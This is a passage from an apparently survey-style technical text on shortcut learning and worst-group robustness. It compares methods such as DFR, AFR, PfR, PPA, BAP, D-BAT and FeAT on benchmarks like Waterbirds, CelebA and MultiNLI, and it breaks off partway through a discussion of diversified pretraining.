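Current models can also exploit MultiNLI's cues without being fine-tuned on it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all nouns from the sentences and measured how much of eight language models' above-chance accuracy remained. The seven that answer directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Size made little difference on MultiNLI, where OLMo 3 kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and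 70% with 32 billion. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%).

Memorised test questions can't fully explain this, because all eight models also kept more accuracy on newly written pairs in MultiNLI's style than on new pairs without its usual cues. However, the test shows only that the models can use the cues when the nouns are missing, not that they depend on the cues in complete sentences.

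In Matton and colleagues' second task, the models already used a shortcut before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning could reduce it. The models graded solutions to mathematics problems, each followed by a remark saying whether the user thought it was correct. In the test set, the user called 95% of the correct solutions incorrect. Without fine-tuning, the models had an AUC of 0.113, so they mostly agreed with the user. Deleting the remark raised the AUC to 0.619. With the remark still in place, fine-tuning on data where the user's opinion was uninformative raised the AUC to as much as 0.791. Fine-tuning on data where the opinion was usually correct lowered it to below 0.08.

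## What must be known about the shortcut for a cheap fix to work?

Fixes such as DFR reuse the features that a network already has and change how much weight each one gets. They need some information about which feature the user wants. If a feature that tracks the bird and a feature that tracks the background both predict the labels, nothing in their values shows which one is the core feature. The information can come from group labels, the model's own errors, a description in words, or a mask that separates the object from its background.

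### Group labels on a small set

DFR needs the most explicit information, a group label for every example used to fit the new head. LaBonte et al. (2023) tested how many of these examples have to come from the worst group. Starting from a balanced set, they replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, the full set has 92 images from each group, and the version with 25% of the worst group has 23 blond men and 161 blond women. On average over the four standard benchmarks, the first 25% of the worst-group examples produced 67% of the total improvement over ERM. Some of that improvement came from balancing the classes, which the ERM baseline didn't do.

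DFR can work with a few dozen labelled examples of the worst group, but it can do harm with only a handful of labels in total. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) trained DFR on 0.5% of the labelled Waterbirds validation images, or about five images. The new head overfitted them, and its WGA fell below that of ERM.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out sets, and traced the gains from a new head to the held-out set's better group balance. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks also trained on the held-out data. The new head clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out set was less balanced. On MultiNLI, however,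 WGA fell as the groups approached equal size, which the paper explains by citing an earlier finding that the best mix for MultiNLI contains more majority examples. Even when group labels identify the exceptions, someone still has to decide how much weight to give them.

### Class labels alone

Balancing the classes needs no group labels, and sometimes it nearly balances the groups as well. The table shows the worst-group accuracy (WGA) that LaBonte and colleagues got by fitting new heads on held-out data.

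| Dataset | Class-balanced ERM | New head, no balancing | New head, balanced classes | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On average, the head with balanced classes reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, against 76% without balancing. But the results were uneven, and on MultiNLI this head did worse than class-balanced ERM.

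The group sizes explain much of the difference. In CivilComments, giving the two classes equal weight leaves each of the four groups with between 19% and 31% of the total, which is close to balanced. In CelebA, the same step leaves blond men with about 3%, because 94% of the blond people are women. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing. Waterbirds is a special case because whoever built its held-out set had to know the shortcut in order to show each kind of bird equally often on land and water.

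LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch". They trained on 95% of the training data and fitted a new head on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. This raised WGA by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data, even though the two parts had the same group imbalance. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, which shares two authors with that study, largely explains the gain. The ERM baseline balanced the classes by sampling the rarer class more often, which can make WGA collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Fitting only a linear head avoids this problem, so the new head recovered WGA that a better balancing method would not have lost. When neither stage balanced the classes, the new head was no better than ERM.

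*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis by another author of that paper, reaches the same conclusion about group balance. It also reports that the features of minority groups vary more along their main direction than those of majority groups. Equal numbers of examples wouldn't remove this difference, so imbalance may be only part of the problem.

### Using the model's errors to find exceptions

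If a network relies on a shortcut, many of its errors will be on examples where the shortcut fails. Qiu and colleagues use this in automatic feature reweighting (AFR). They train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to refit its head. The split matters because a network that has fitted every training example makes no errors on them. Each held-out example $i$ gets a weight

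$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly errors count. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example whose correct class got a probability of 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as one of the same class at 0.95. On Waterbirds, this value gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. A penalty also keeps the new head close to the old one.

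| Dataset | ERM | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

In the last row, the task is to detect pneumonia and the shortcut is which of two collections an X-ray came from. AFR fits the head without group labels and comes within four points of DFR on every dataset except CelebA. It does use group labels to choose $\gamma$ and the penalty strength, but on Waterbirds five labelled images were almost enough for this, although the same five were too few for DFR.

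The method fails on CelebA because ERM makes errors on blond women as well as blond men, and the women are so much more numerous that they take up most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best possible weights from the ERM predictions and class labels, but even these weights didn't balance the groups. With weights based on the true groups, the same procedure reached about 86%. The four-point shortfall therefore comes from a lack of information about the groups rather than from the features.

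Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from LaBonte and colleagues, chooses examples by disagreement between models instead of errors. It compares the final ERM network with a copy saved earlier in training and picks the held-out examples on which the two differ most. A person then labels the class of these examples, sometimes as few as 20, and the last layer is finetuned on them. Worst-group accuracy was 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI, close to DFR on both.

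Choosing examples on which the two networks disagree has an advantage when it isn't clear which network is more biased. On CivilComments, WGA falls during training, so the early network is less biased and its errors don't identify the exceptions well. Choosing examples by the final network's errors gave 62.7% there, against 79.1% for disagreement. However, a random choice gave 80.5%, and also came within two points of disagreement on Waterbirds. The evidence that disagreement finds especially useful examples therefore comes mainly from CelebA and MultiNLI.

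### A description of the shortcut

Someone who knows the shortcut but has no group labels can describe it to a pretrained model. Setlur and colleagues found that such models detect shortcuts well, and based their method, Prompting for Robustness (PfR), on this finding.

1. Ask the pretrained model about the shortcut in each labelled training example, such as whether the background is land or water.
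2. Combine its answers with the class labels to form predicted groups.
3. Train a linear head that minimizes the loss of the worst predicted group, as in Group DRO.

PfR reached 91.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 93.2% for Group DRO with true group labels. It was also within three points of Group DRO on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. So the description is useful for sorting the training data, although adding it to the classification prompt had helped little.

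PfR depends on how accurately the model recognises the shortcut. Setlur and colleagues prove that its worst-group error is at most about Group DRO's error bound plus the model's error rate on the shortcut. Even a small error rate can matter because the minority groups are small. Suppose the model mislabels 5% of Waterbirds backgrounds. It correctly assigns about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land to their group, but it also adds about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, so about half of the predicted group doesn't belong there. PfR's results suggest that it can tolerate a fair amount of this mislabelling.

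PfR was also tested on a shortcut without public labels. GPT-4V marked which of 2,400 chest X-rays show a chest drain, and PfR raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) for detecting a collapsed lung from 51.8% to 68.6%. The groups in this test also come from GPT-4V's annotations, so its mistakes affect the reported accuracy as well as the training.

A description of the wrong shortcut is useless, and PfR cannot discover a shortcut that nobody has thought of. It also needs some labelled exceptions to the shortcut, because if every waterbird in the training data is on water, even a perfect description produces an empty group.

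### Using CLIP's knowledge of the class names

The text vectors that models such as CLIP produce for class names also contain information about the core feature. Zhang and Ré, in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), used zero-shot classification to find examples that need correcting. They tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy.

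That largest gap is for a CLIP ResNet-50 on Living-17, where the model's average accuracy was 86.7% but it recognised only 6.0% of the worst group. The groups in Living-17 are different animals within a class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape", so the gap doesn't come from the usual kind of shortcut. On Waterbirds, the gap was 55.6 points.

Their remedy is an adapter, a small two-layer network that changes CLIP's image vectors while CLIP itself stays frozen. For each class, training uses three kinds of image:

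- an image that CLIP misclassified
- images of the same class that CLIP classified correctly, which the adapter learns to place close to the first
- similar images from other classes, which it learns to move away

The method aims to give a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water similar vectors. With the CLIP ResNet-50, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 60.8% and 36.1% for an adapter trained in the ordinary way. On Living-17, where the groups were about equally common in training, the ordinary adapter did better (70.7% against 62.0%). So the method seems to be most useful when the training data are unbalanced.

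The method needs class labels for training and group labels on validation data for choosing settings. It also assumes that CLIP's zero-shot errors fall mostly on groups underrepresented in the training data. This may not hold, because CLIP learned its biases from other data.

Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), from Zhu and colleagues, makes the errors more informative by deliberately training a biased classifier. First, it removes the class-name directions from CLIP's image vectors. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the text vectors of the class names, it multiplies each image vector by

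$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z.$$

Suppose there is one core direction and one spurious direction, and the class name points along the core one. This then turns $(c, s)$ into $(0, s)$. A head trained on the result has to rely on the shortcut, so it misclassifies examples where the shortcut fails.

PPA then assigns each training image to a pseudo-group based on its class and whether the biased head classified it correctly. A second head learns to predict these pseudo-groups from the original vectors. During training, PPA adds a bonus to each pseudo-group's score that grows with the group's frequency, so the head doesn't have to learn to favour common groups. After training, PPA drops the bonus and adds up the weights of the pseudo-groups in each class, which leaves an ordinary linear head.

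With the CLIP ResNet-50, the biased head misclassified 80% of the worst Waterbirds group in the training data. These images made up 44% of the examples it flagged, compared with 24% for an older method that uses an ERM model's errors. The next table shows WGA with and without the projection, and with true group labels.

| Dataset | No projection | PPA | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.6% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
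| CelebA | 70.0% | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| MetaShift | 89.2% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

True group labels would add at most 2.5 points, so CLIP's text vectors for the class names replace most of what the labels provide. This works only if those vectors represent the core feature. In Setlur and colleagues' theory, "waterbird" and "water" have nearly the same vector, and projecting it out would also remove the shortcut. The results suggest that CLIP separates such pairs well enough on these datasets.

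PPA needs exceptions as well. One of the benchmarks, BAR, contains images of six actions. In the original training set, each action always occurs in a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, but in the test set it occurs elsewhere. To use BAR, Zhu and colleagues moved 5% of the test images into the training set. They also selected PPA's models by worst-group validation accuracy on every benchmark except BAR, which has no validation set.

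### Making exceptions by cutting out the object

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report a method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), that works even when the labelled data have no exceptions to the shortcut. Unlike the other methods here, BAP changes CLIP's image encoder before freezing it.

First, they cut an object out of its picture and paste it onto many random backgrounds. CLIP turns each result into a vector, and the average of these vectors becomes the object's anchor. This works because CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one for the object and one for the background. With $K$ backgrounds, the anchor before rescaling is approximately

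$$v_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}.$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the same constant for every object, so it carries no information about the class. The method then trains the encoder to map each object to its anchor vector on any background, freezes the encoder, and fits an ordinary linear head on the biased data. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds.

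| Method | CLIP, 95% correlation | CLIP, 100% correlation | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Control trained on the same pasted images | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

BAP performs almost the same whether or not the labelled data contain exceptions. The control learned to classify the same pasted images by their labels, so the gain doesn't come only from seeing more images.

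The masks supply the missing information, which is that the bird matters and the background doesn't. Randomly pasting the cut-out birds onto backgrounds then produces as many counterexamples as needed. This step doesn't need class labels. Masks for 50 objects were enough to come within 3 points of the result with about 5,000. With rough boxes instead of exact outlines, WGA on the perfectly correlated data was 82.5%.

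Waterbirds is an easy test for BAP because BAP's pasted pictures closely resemble it and come from the same two image collections. Zaazou and Thomas therefore also tested real photographs, again with a perfect correlation in the training data. On two pairs of similar bird species, BAP raised WGA by more than 10 points over an ordinary probe. When all the cars were on grass and all the trucks on water, the gain was 30 points, even though the encoder's training objects included no trucks.

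BAP can't help when the shortcut is part of the object. In CelebA, gender and hair colour belong to the same person, so no mask can separate them. BAP also makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds.

### Asking for the right labels

A person can label a few well-chosen examples instead of describing the shortcut in advance. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of red squares and blue circles, where the task could be to classify either colour or shape. The label of one blue square would show which.

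In active learning, a model trains on a small labelled set and then selects examples from an unlabelled pool for a person to label. Tamkin and colleagues select the examples where the model assigns the lowest probability to its top class. They add the newly labelled examples to the training set, retrain and repeat.

On Waterbirds, letting the pretrained model choose which examples to label raised average accuracy by 11 points over random selection, and accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds by 25 points. It needed a fifth as many labels to reach random selection's final accuracy. Mismatched birds made up a far larger share of the model's choices than of the pool, although the model was given no indication that backgrounds mattered. The reduction in labels was smaller on three other datasets, where random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many.

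Networks without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and sometimes did worse. The earlier example with a bird feature $b$ and a background feature $g$ suggests why. A classifier with the score $2.20\,b + 2.94\,g$ gives its preferred class a probability of 99% when the two features agree, but only 68% when they disagree, so its predictions are least certain on the examples that would help. If a network has learned only the background, that probability is 95% in both cases and can't be used to find the exceptions. Consistent with this, Tamkin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate the four combinations of bird and background much better in pretrained networks.

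This approach needs no prior knowledge of the shortcut and no group labels. But the pool must contain examples where the shortcut fails, and the person who labels them must know what the task is.

### When nothing identifies the intended feature

The hardest case has a perfect correlation, no description and no counterexamples. Suppose each training picture has a bird feature $b$ and a background feature $g$, and both always equal the label:

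| Training picture | $b$ | $g$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Landbird on land | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

If one person labels these pictures by the bird and another labels them by the background, they produce the same dataset. If both then use the same pretrained network and training method, they get the same classifier.

A waterbird on land has $b=+1$ and $g=-1$, so the first person wants that classifier to answer $+1$ and the second wants $-1$. If it answers $+1$ with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ for the first person and $1-q$ for the second, so it does no better than a coin toss for at least one of them. This holds for any pretrained network, however good its features are.

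Pretraining can only change which feature the classifier uses by default. Suppose the network outputs the background on twice the scale of the bird, as $(b, 2g)$. Every training input is then either $(1,2)$ or $(-1,-2)$, so a linear head that starts at zero can only move along the direction $(1,2)$. Its score ends up proportional to

$$b + 4g,$$

which follows the background whenever the two disagree. If the bird has the larger scale instead, the score is proportional to $4b + g$ and follows the bird. Both heads classify all the training pictures correctly. A network that emphasises objects will often suit people's purposes, since they usually want to classify objects, but it will fail someone who wants to classify habitats.

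Class names can take a task out of this category. Calling the classes "waterbird" and "landbird" rather than 1 and 0 describes the core feature, and a model such as CLIP can use that description. Unlabelled pictures of waterbirds on land are less informative, because they show that the bird and the background can vary separately but not which one determines the label. If training had produced one classifier that uses the bird and another that uses the background, as diversification methods try to do, a single correct label on one of these pictures would be enough to choose between them.

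## Does deliberate diversification still add anything to a pretrained model?

Deliberate diversification helps most when a network learns its features from scratch and a shortcut predicts the label in every training example. When it is applied to a pretrained network, the measured gains are mostly a point or two. Stronger evidence supports a related idea, that several separately trained networks together contain more useful features than any one of them does alone, even when the networks are large.

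### Making classifiers rely on different features

We can use a labelled exception to choose between a bird classifier and a background classifier only if training has produced both. To produce such alternatives, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers on the same data at the same time and penalize any two for responding to the same features.

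Let $h_k$ be the features of training example $k$, and let $F_1, \dots, F_n$ be small classifiers that all receive these features. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i \text{loss}(F_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla_h F_i^\star(h_k)\cdot\nabla_h F_j^\star(h_k),$$

where $F_i^\star$ is the score of the class that classifier $i$ ranks highest. The first term is the ordinary ERM loss, which makes every classifier fit the labels. In the second term, the gradient $\nabla_h F_i^\star$ measures how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly, so it indicates which features the classifier uses. The dot product of two gradients is large when two classifiers use the same features in the same way, and $\lambda$ controls how much this costs.

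Suppose again that the bird feature $b$ and the background feature $g$ both always equal the label. If two linear classifiers both use $g$ as their score, each has the gradient $(0,1)$, so the dot product of their gradients is 1. If one uses $b$ instead, its gradient becomes $(1,0)$ and the dot product falls to 0, while both still fit every label. Making the classifiers' weights differ would be less reliable, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function.

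Teney and colleagues first tested this on collages of four pictures, an extension of Shah and colleagues' composite images. Each picture comes from a different dataset and predicts the label perfectly in training. For each test set, they made three of the four pictures random, then recorded the best of 32 classifiers. The last column comes from networks trained with only one informative picture, so it shows what this small architecture can achieve.

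| Informative picture | 32 random starts | 32 diversified | Trained on that picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Without the penalty, all 32 networks used only the digit, but with it, some classifiers learned each of the other pictures, usually one picture per classifier. Picking the best of 32 can't explain the difference, since the best of the 32 networks with random starts still scored at chance. The harder pictures needed more classifiers, and even 96 of them reached only 61.7% on the photographs.

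The gain from diversification was much smaller on pretrained features. The experiment on BAR, a dataset of six actions in typical places, used 64 small classifiers trained on features from a frozen ResNet-50.

| Training method | Average classifier | All 64 combined | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradients | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
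| Penalty on the size of the outputs | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Diversity penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

Diversification improved the best classifier by 2.2 points, but two generic penalties unrelated to diversity did almost as well. On PACS, where a network trains on three visual styles and classifies pictures in a fourth, the best classifier's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

Teney and colleagues used the test set to pick the best classifier, so these figures show what perfect selection could achieve. Their choice carried over to a separate collection of photographs, where the classifier that did best on PACS art paintings had an AUC of 0.797, against 0.746 for the best classifier from ordinary training. But someone without the test set would probably need hundreds of labelled examples from the new setting to pick out a classifier that is two points better than the rest,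 and with that many examples they could fit a new head directly, as DFR does.

Freezing the network also limits diversification, because the 64 classifiers can combine existing features in different ways but can't add ones the network doesn't compute. With the collages, by contrast, the networks had to learn to extract features from the photographs.

### Disagreeing on unlabelled pictures

Comparing gradients on the training data is an indirect way to make classifiers differ on new data. If unlabelled pictures from the new setting are available, training can compare the classifiers' answers on those pictures instead. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces a method of this kind called D-BAT. It starts from a classifier $h_1$ that somebody has already trained with ERM, and trains a second classifier $h_2$ to minimize

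$$\mathcal{L}(h_2; x, y) + \alpha\, \mathcal{A}(h_1, h_2; \tilde{x}),$$

where $x$ is a labelled training picture and $\tilde{x}$ is an unlabelled one. The first term makes $h_2$ fit the labels, and the second is large when the two classifiers agree about $\tilde{x}$.

With two classes, $\mathcal{A}$ can be minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifiers give different answers. Suppose $\tilde{x}$ shows a gull in a forest and $h_1$ gives "landbird" a probability of 95%. If $h_2$ also gives it 95%, they disagree with probability $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$, and the penalty is 2.35. If $h_2$ gives it 5%, they disagree with probability 0.905, and the penalty is 0.10. If $h_2$ uses the bird, it can disagree with $h_1$ here and still fit the training labels, because bird and background always match in the training images.

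*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) adds a step for choosing between the classifiers. Its method, DivDis, uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting to learn several classifiers that fit the training labels, then uses a few labels from that setting to select one. The paper reports that DivDis performs much better than earlier methods when the training data leave the task highly ambiguous.

Both methods depend on the unlabelled pictures. If the pool contains only gulls on water and sparrows in forests, a second classifier can disagree with the first only by getting pictures wrong. Even with a good pool, disagreement doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, since $h_2$ could satisfy the penalty by using another irrelevant property, such as the lighting.

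Active learning needs the same two ingredients, and Tamkin and colleagues' pretrained networks could already use their uncertainty to find the informative exceptions. This suggests that DivDis and D-BAT add less when pretraining has already made both the bird and the background decodable. They should matter more if the network represents only the background, because training for disagreement then pushes the network to learn the bird.

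### Learning from misclassified examples

A third approach needs only the labelled training data. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents one version, called feature-augmented training (FeAT). It repeatedly looks for training examples the network gets wrong, on the assumption that they contain features it hasn't learned yet.

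Their motivation is partly theoretical. They prove that ERM, in a small convolutional network, learns core and spurious features together, but learns the spurious one faster if it correlates more strongly with the label. They also analyse a well-known robust training method that looks for a predictor whose final layer is optimal in several training environments at once. This method strengthens the core feature after enough ERM training, but weakens it further if ERM has learned it poorly. So a method that only reweights features may need another method to learn them first.

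In each round $k$, FeAT gives the network $\varphi$ a new head $w_k$ and minimizes

$$\max_{i}\; \ell_{D^{a}_i}(w_k \circ \varphi) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i} \ell_{D^{r}_i}(w_i \circ \varphi).$$

The sets $D^a_i$ are the full training set and the examples that the network misclassified after each earlier round. Minimizing the largest loss among them forces the network to learn the features that the misclassified examples require. The sets $D^r_i$ contain the examples that it classified correctly. The second term penalizes each old head $w_i$ for errors on these examples, which keeps earlier features from disappearing. On Waterbirds, the network might learn the background in the first round and misclassify many waterbirds on land. In the second round, it would have to learn features of the bird, while the second term preserved the background features.

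A network that uses a perfect shortcut makes no training errors, so FeAT has no misclassified examples from which to learn new features. The diversity penalty and the disagreement methods don't have this limitation.

FeAT can help a lot when networks are trained from random weights. In one coloured-digit task, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. After robust training on frozen ERM features, accuracy with new colours was 59.8%. With FeAT features, it was 70.6%, close to an oracle's 72.0%.

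Accuracy depends heavily on the number of rounds, though. In this task, accuracy with the new colours was 11% after one round, 71% after two and 10% after three. In a version where shape was the better predictor, accuracy after each of the first four rounds was 74%, 17%, 85% and 12%. FeAT stops when the accuracy on the training set plus the accuracy on the retained examples falls below 130%. This sum was 160% and 134% for the best rounds, and 129% for the bad third round in the first task. Using this rule led to the right choice both times, but the sums of 134% and 129% were close to the cutoff.

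### FeAT after refitting the head

Chen and colleagues also applied DFR to the features from ERM, FeAT and an older method called Bonsai. Like FeAT, Bonsai looks for features that earlier training missed, but it trains a new network in each round and then combines the networks. All three methods used the same architectures and number of training steps. The measures differ by dataset, but higher is always better.

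| Dataset | Measure | ERM + DFR | Bonsai + DFR | FeAT + DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue from several hospitals) | Average accuracy | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 77.3% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| FMOW | Worst region | 42.0% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| iWildCam (animals in camera traps) | F1 averaged over species | 23.2% | 21.4% | 23.5% |
| Amazon reviews | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | 48.0% | 46.7% | 49.3% |

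FeAT's largest gain over ERM is 1.6 points, on FMOW, where results varied by more than a point between runs. The 1.3-point gain on Amazon may be the smallest the metric can show, since it seems to correspond to one more correct review out of 75. The CivilComments and Amazon experiments both use DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, so the small gains there come from training that started with pretrained features.

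FeAT's features did help when models kept their original heads. On CivilComments, starting ordinary training from FeAT's features instead of ERM's raised WGA from 55.5% to 68.1%. With Group DRO, the same change raised it from 69.5% to 71.3%. The difference disappeared when DFR retrained the head. FeAT had therefore made the core feature easier for a biased head to use, without making it more decodable. Izmailov and colleagues found the same when they compared Group DRO with ERM.

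The comparison has two weaknesses. FeAT used more compute than ERM for the same number of steps, taking 80% longer on Camelyon17 and 16% longer on CivilComments. Chen and colleagues also fitted the DFR head partly on test data for Camelyon17, iWildCam and Amazon, so those scores are higher than a user could expect. Neither weakness would hide a large benefit from FeAT, since extra training time would favour it and all three methods had the same access to test data.

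### Why one pretraining run may not be enough

All of these methods start from the task's own data. A more basic objection to relying on pretraining is that the pretraining run may discard features that a later task needs. Zhang and Bottou (2023) make this argument in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, using networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

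For a set of features $\Phi$, let $C_P^*(\Phi)$ be the lowest expected loss that any linear head can reach on data from the distribution $P$. Adding features can't raise this loss, because a head can always give the new ones no weight:

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2) \le C_P^*(\Phi_1).$$

Suppose two training runs each find the best possible features for $P$. No larger set of features can do better on $P$, so combining the runs gains nothing there. On a new distribution $Q$, however, the second run may have useful features that the first run lacks.

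For example, one network might recognise gulls by the beak and another by the wings. If either feature is enough for the training task, a head gains nothing on that task from having both. But if a new task requires telling two species apart by their beaks, the first network would do better.

According to Zhang and Bottou, nothing in training favors accumulating such spare features. If the network already has a wing feature, a beak feature doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent may not keep it. Weight decay removes features that look redundant. They demonstrated this with a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Weight decay raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

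In the main experiment, ResNet-50s were trained on ImageNet and their concatenated features were fed to a linear head. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and, with linear probes, on two other tasks, one of which is classifying plant and animal species in iNaturalist.

| Features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
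| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained jointly as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

Ten separate networks are no better than the single wide one on ImageNet, but on iNaturalist they are 11 points better with fewer parameters. The third and fourth rows have the same architecture and differ only in whether the four parts were trained together or separately. When they were trained together, the predictions depended almost entirely on one part, and the accuracies of the parts differed by up to 73 points.

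Even a single training run may learn features that it later loses. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots during one run with large training steps and combined their features. On tasks with only a few examples per class, the combination did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot.

The advantage also appeared in larger models. Two combined vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, beat a single one on ImageNet and beat a still larger transformer by about one point. A combination of four networks that other researchers had pretrained on a billion Instagram images reached 85.5% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, with 2.3 billion parameters. The best single network in that family reached 85.8% with 10 billion. The four networks differed in size as well as in seed, so this result isolates the effect of combining seeds less well than the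 ResNet result does. But all four were already public, so combining them required no new pretraining.

When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned concatenated ResNets as one network, the result performed poorly. They attribute this to the loss of redundant features during that single run. Fine-tuning each network separately and then fitting one head on all the frozen features worked much better.

Networks with the same number of parameters can use different amounts of compute. Yang, Zhang and Bottou returned to the question in *These are Not All the Features You are Looking For* (2025). According to Yunis's summary in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the larger network still did worse on new data than the set of narrower ones when both had the same compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a related result, that ensembles of smaller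 language models can reach a lower loss than one larger model when compute is unlimited.

### Random seeds or deliberate diversity?

Zhang and Bottou deliberately did nothing to make their networks different, so their results support using several networks more than they support any diversification method. Random seeds don't help when one feature is much simpler than the others, as in the collages. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and probably many features of similar difficulty, so different runs can easily learn different features.

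Zhang and Bottou made one direct comparison with deliberate diversity. In Camelyon17, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images come from another. Ordinary training on top of ERM features reached 70.2%. Combining 20 networks with different seeds raised this to 76.4%, and Bonsai reached 78.6% after only two rounds of searching for new features. They take this as a sign that better diversification methods could produce much better features.

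Chen and colleagues didn't find this advantage on the same dataset. With ordinary training in the final step, Bonsai scored 74.0% in their experiments and ERM scored 74.3%. They gave Bonsai less training than its designers recommend, which may explain why they saw no advantage, and results on this dataset vary by 5 to 10 points between runs. But their DFR scores, about 95% for both methods, suggest that ERM's features already contained most of the information a head needed for the new hospital. A head fitted without any images from that hospital did not use this information as well.

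### Diversifying the pretraining runs

Yunis's thesis compares deliberate diversity with random seeds more systematically, and applies the diversity during the initial training instead of adding it to a finished network. It begins with Shah and colleagues' composite images of a digit above a car or truck. After training a network, Yunis records the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix, using singular value decomposition. A new network then starts from random weights and can't use any of the recorded directions. If the columns of $\tilde{V}$ are those directions, each gradient step becomes

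$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - \tilde{V}\tilde{V}^\top).$$

The list grows after every round. GRASP changes the gradient in a similar way, but blocks only one direction per matrix.

In early rounds, the network used only the digit, so swapping the digits between classes made nearly every answer wrong. In later rounds, swapping the photographs made over 60% of the answers wrong, which means the network relied mostly on them. The method achieved this even though the digit matched the class in every training example, and it needed no group labels or unlabelled pictures. The accuracy of a linear probe for cars and trucks improved less, from 65.1% on networks from early rounds to 69.3% on those from late rounds, where the standard deviation was 3.9 points.

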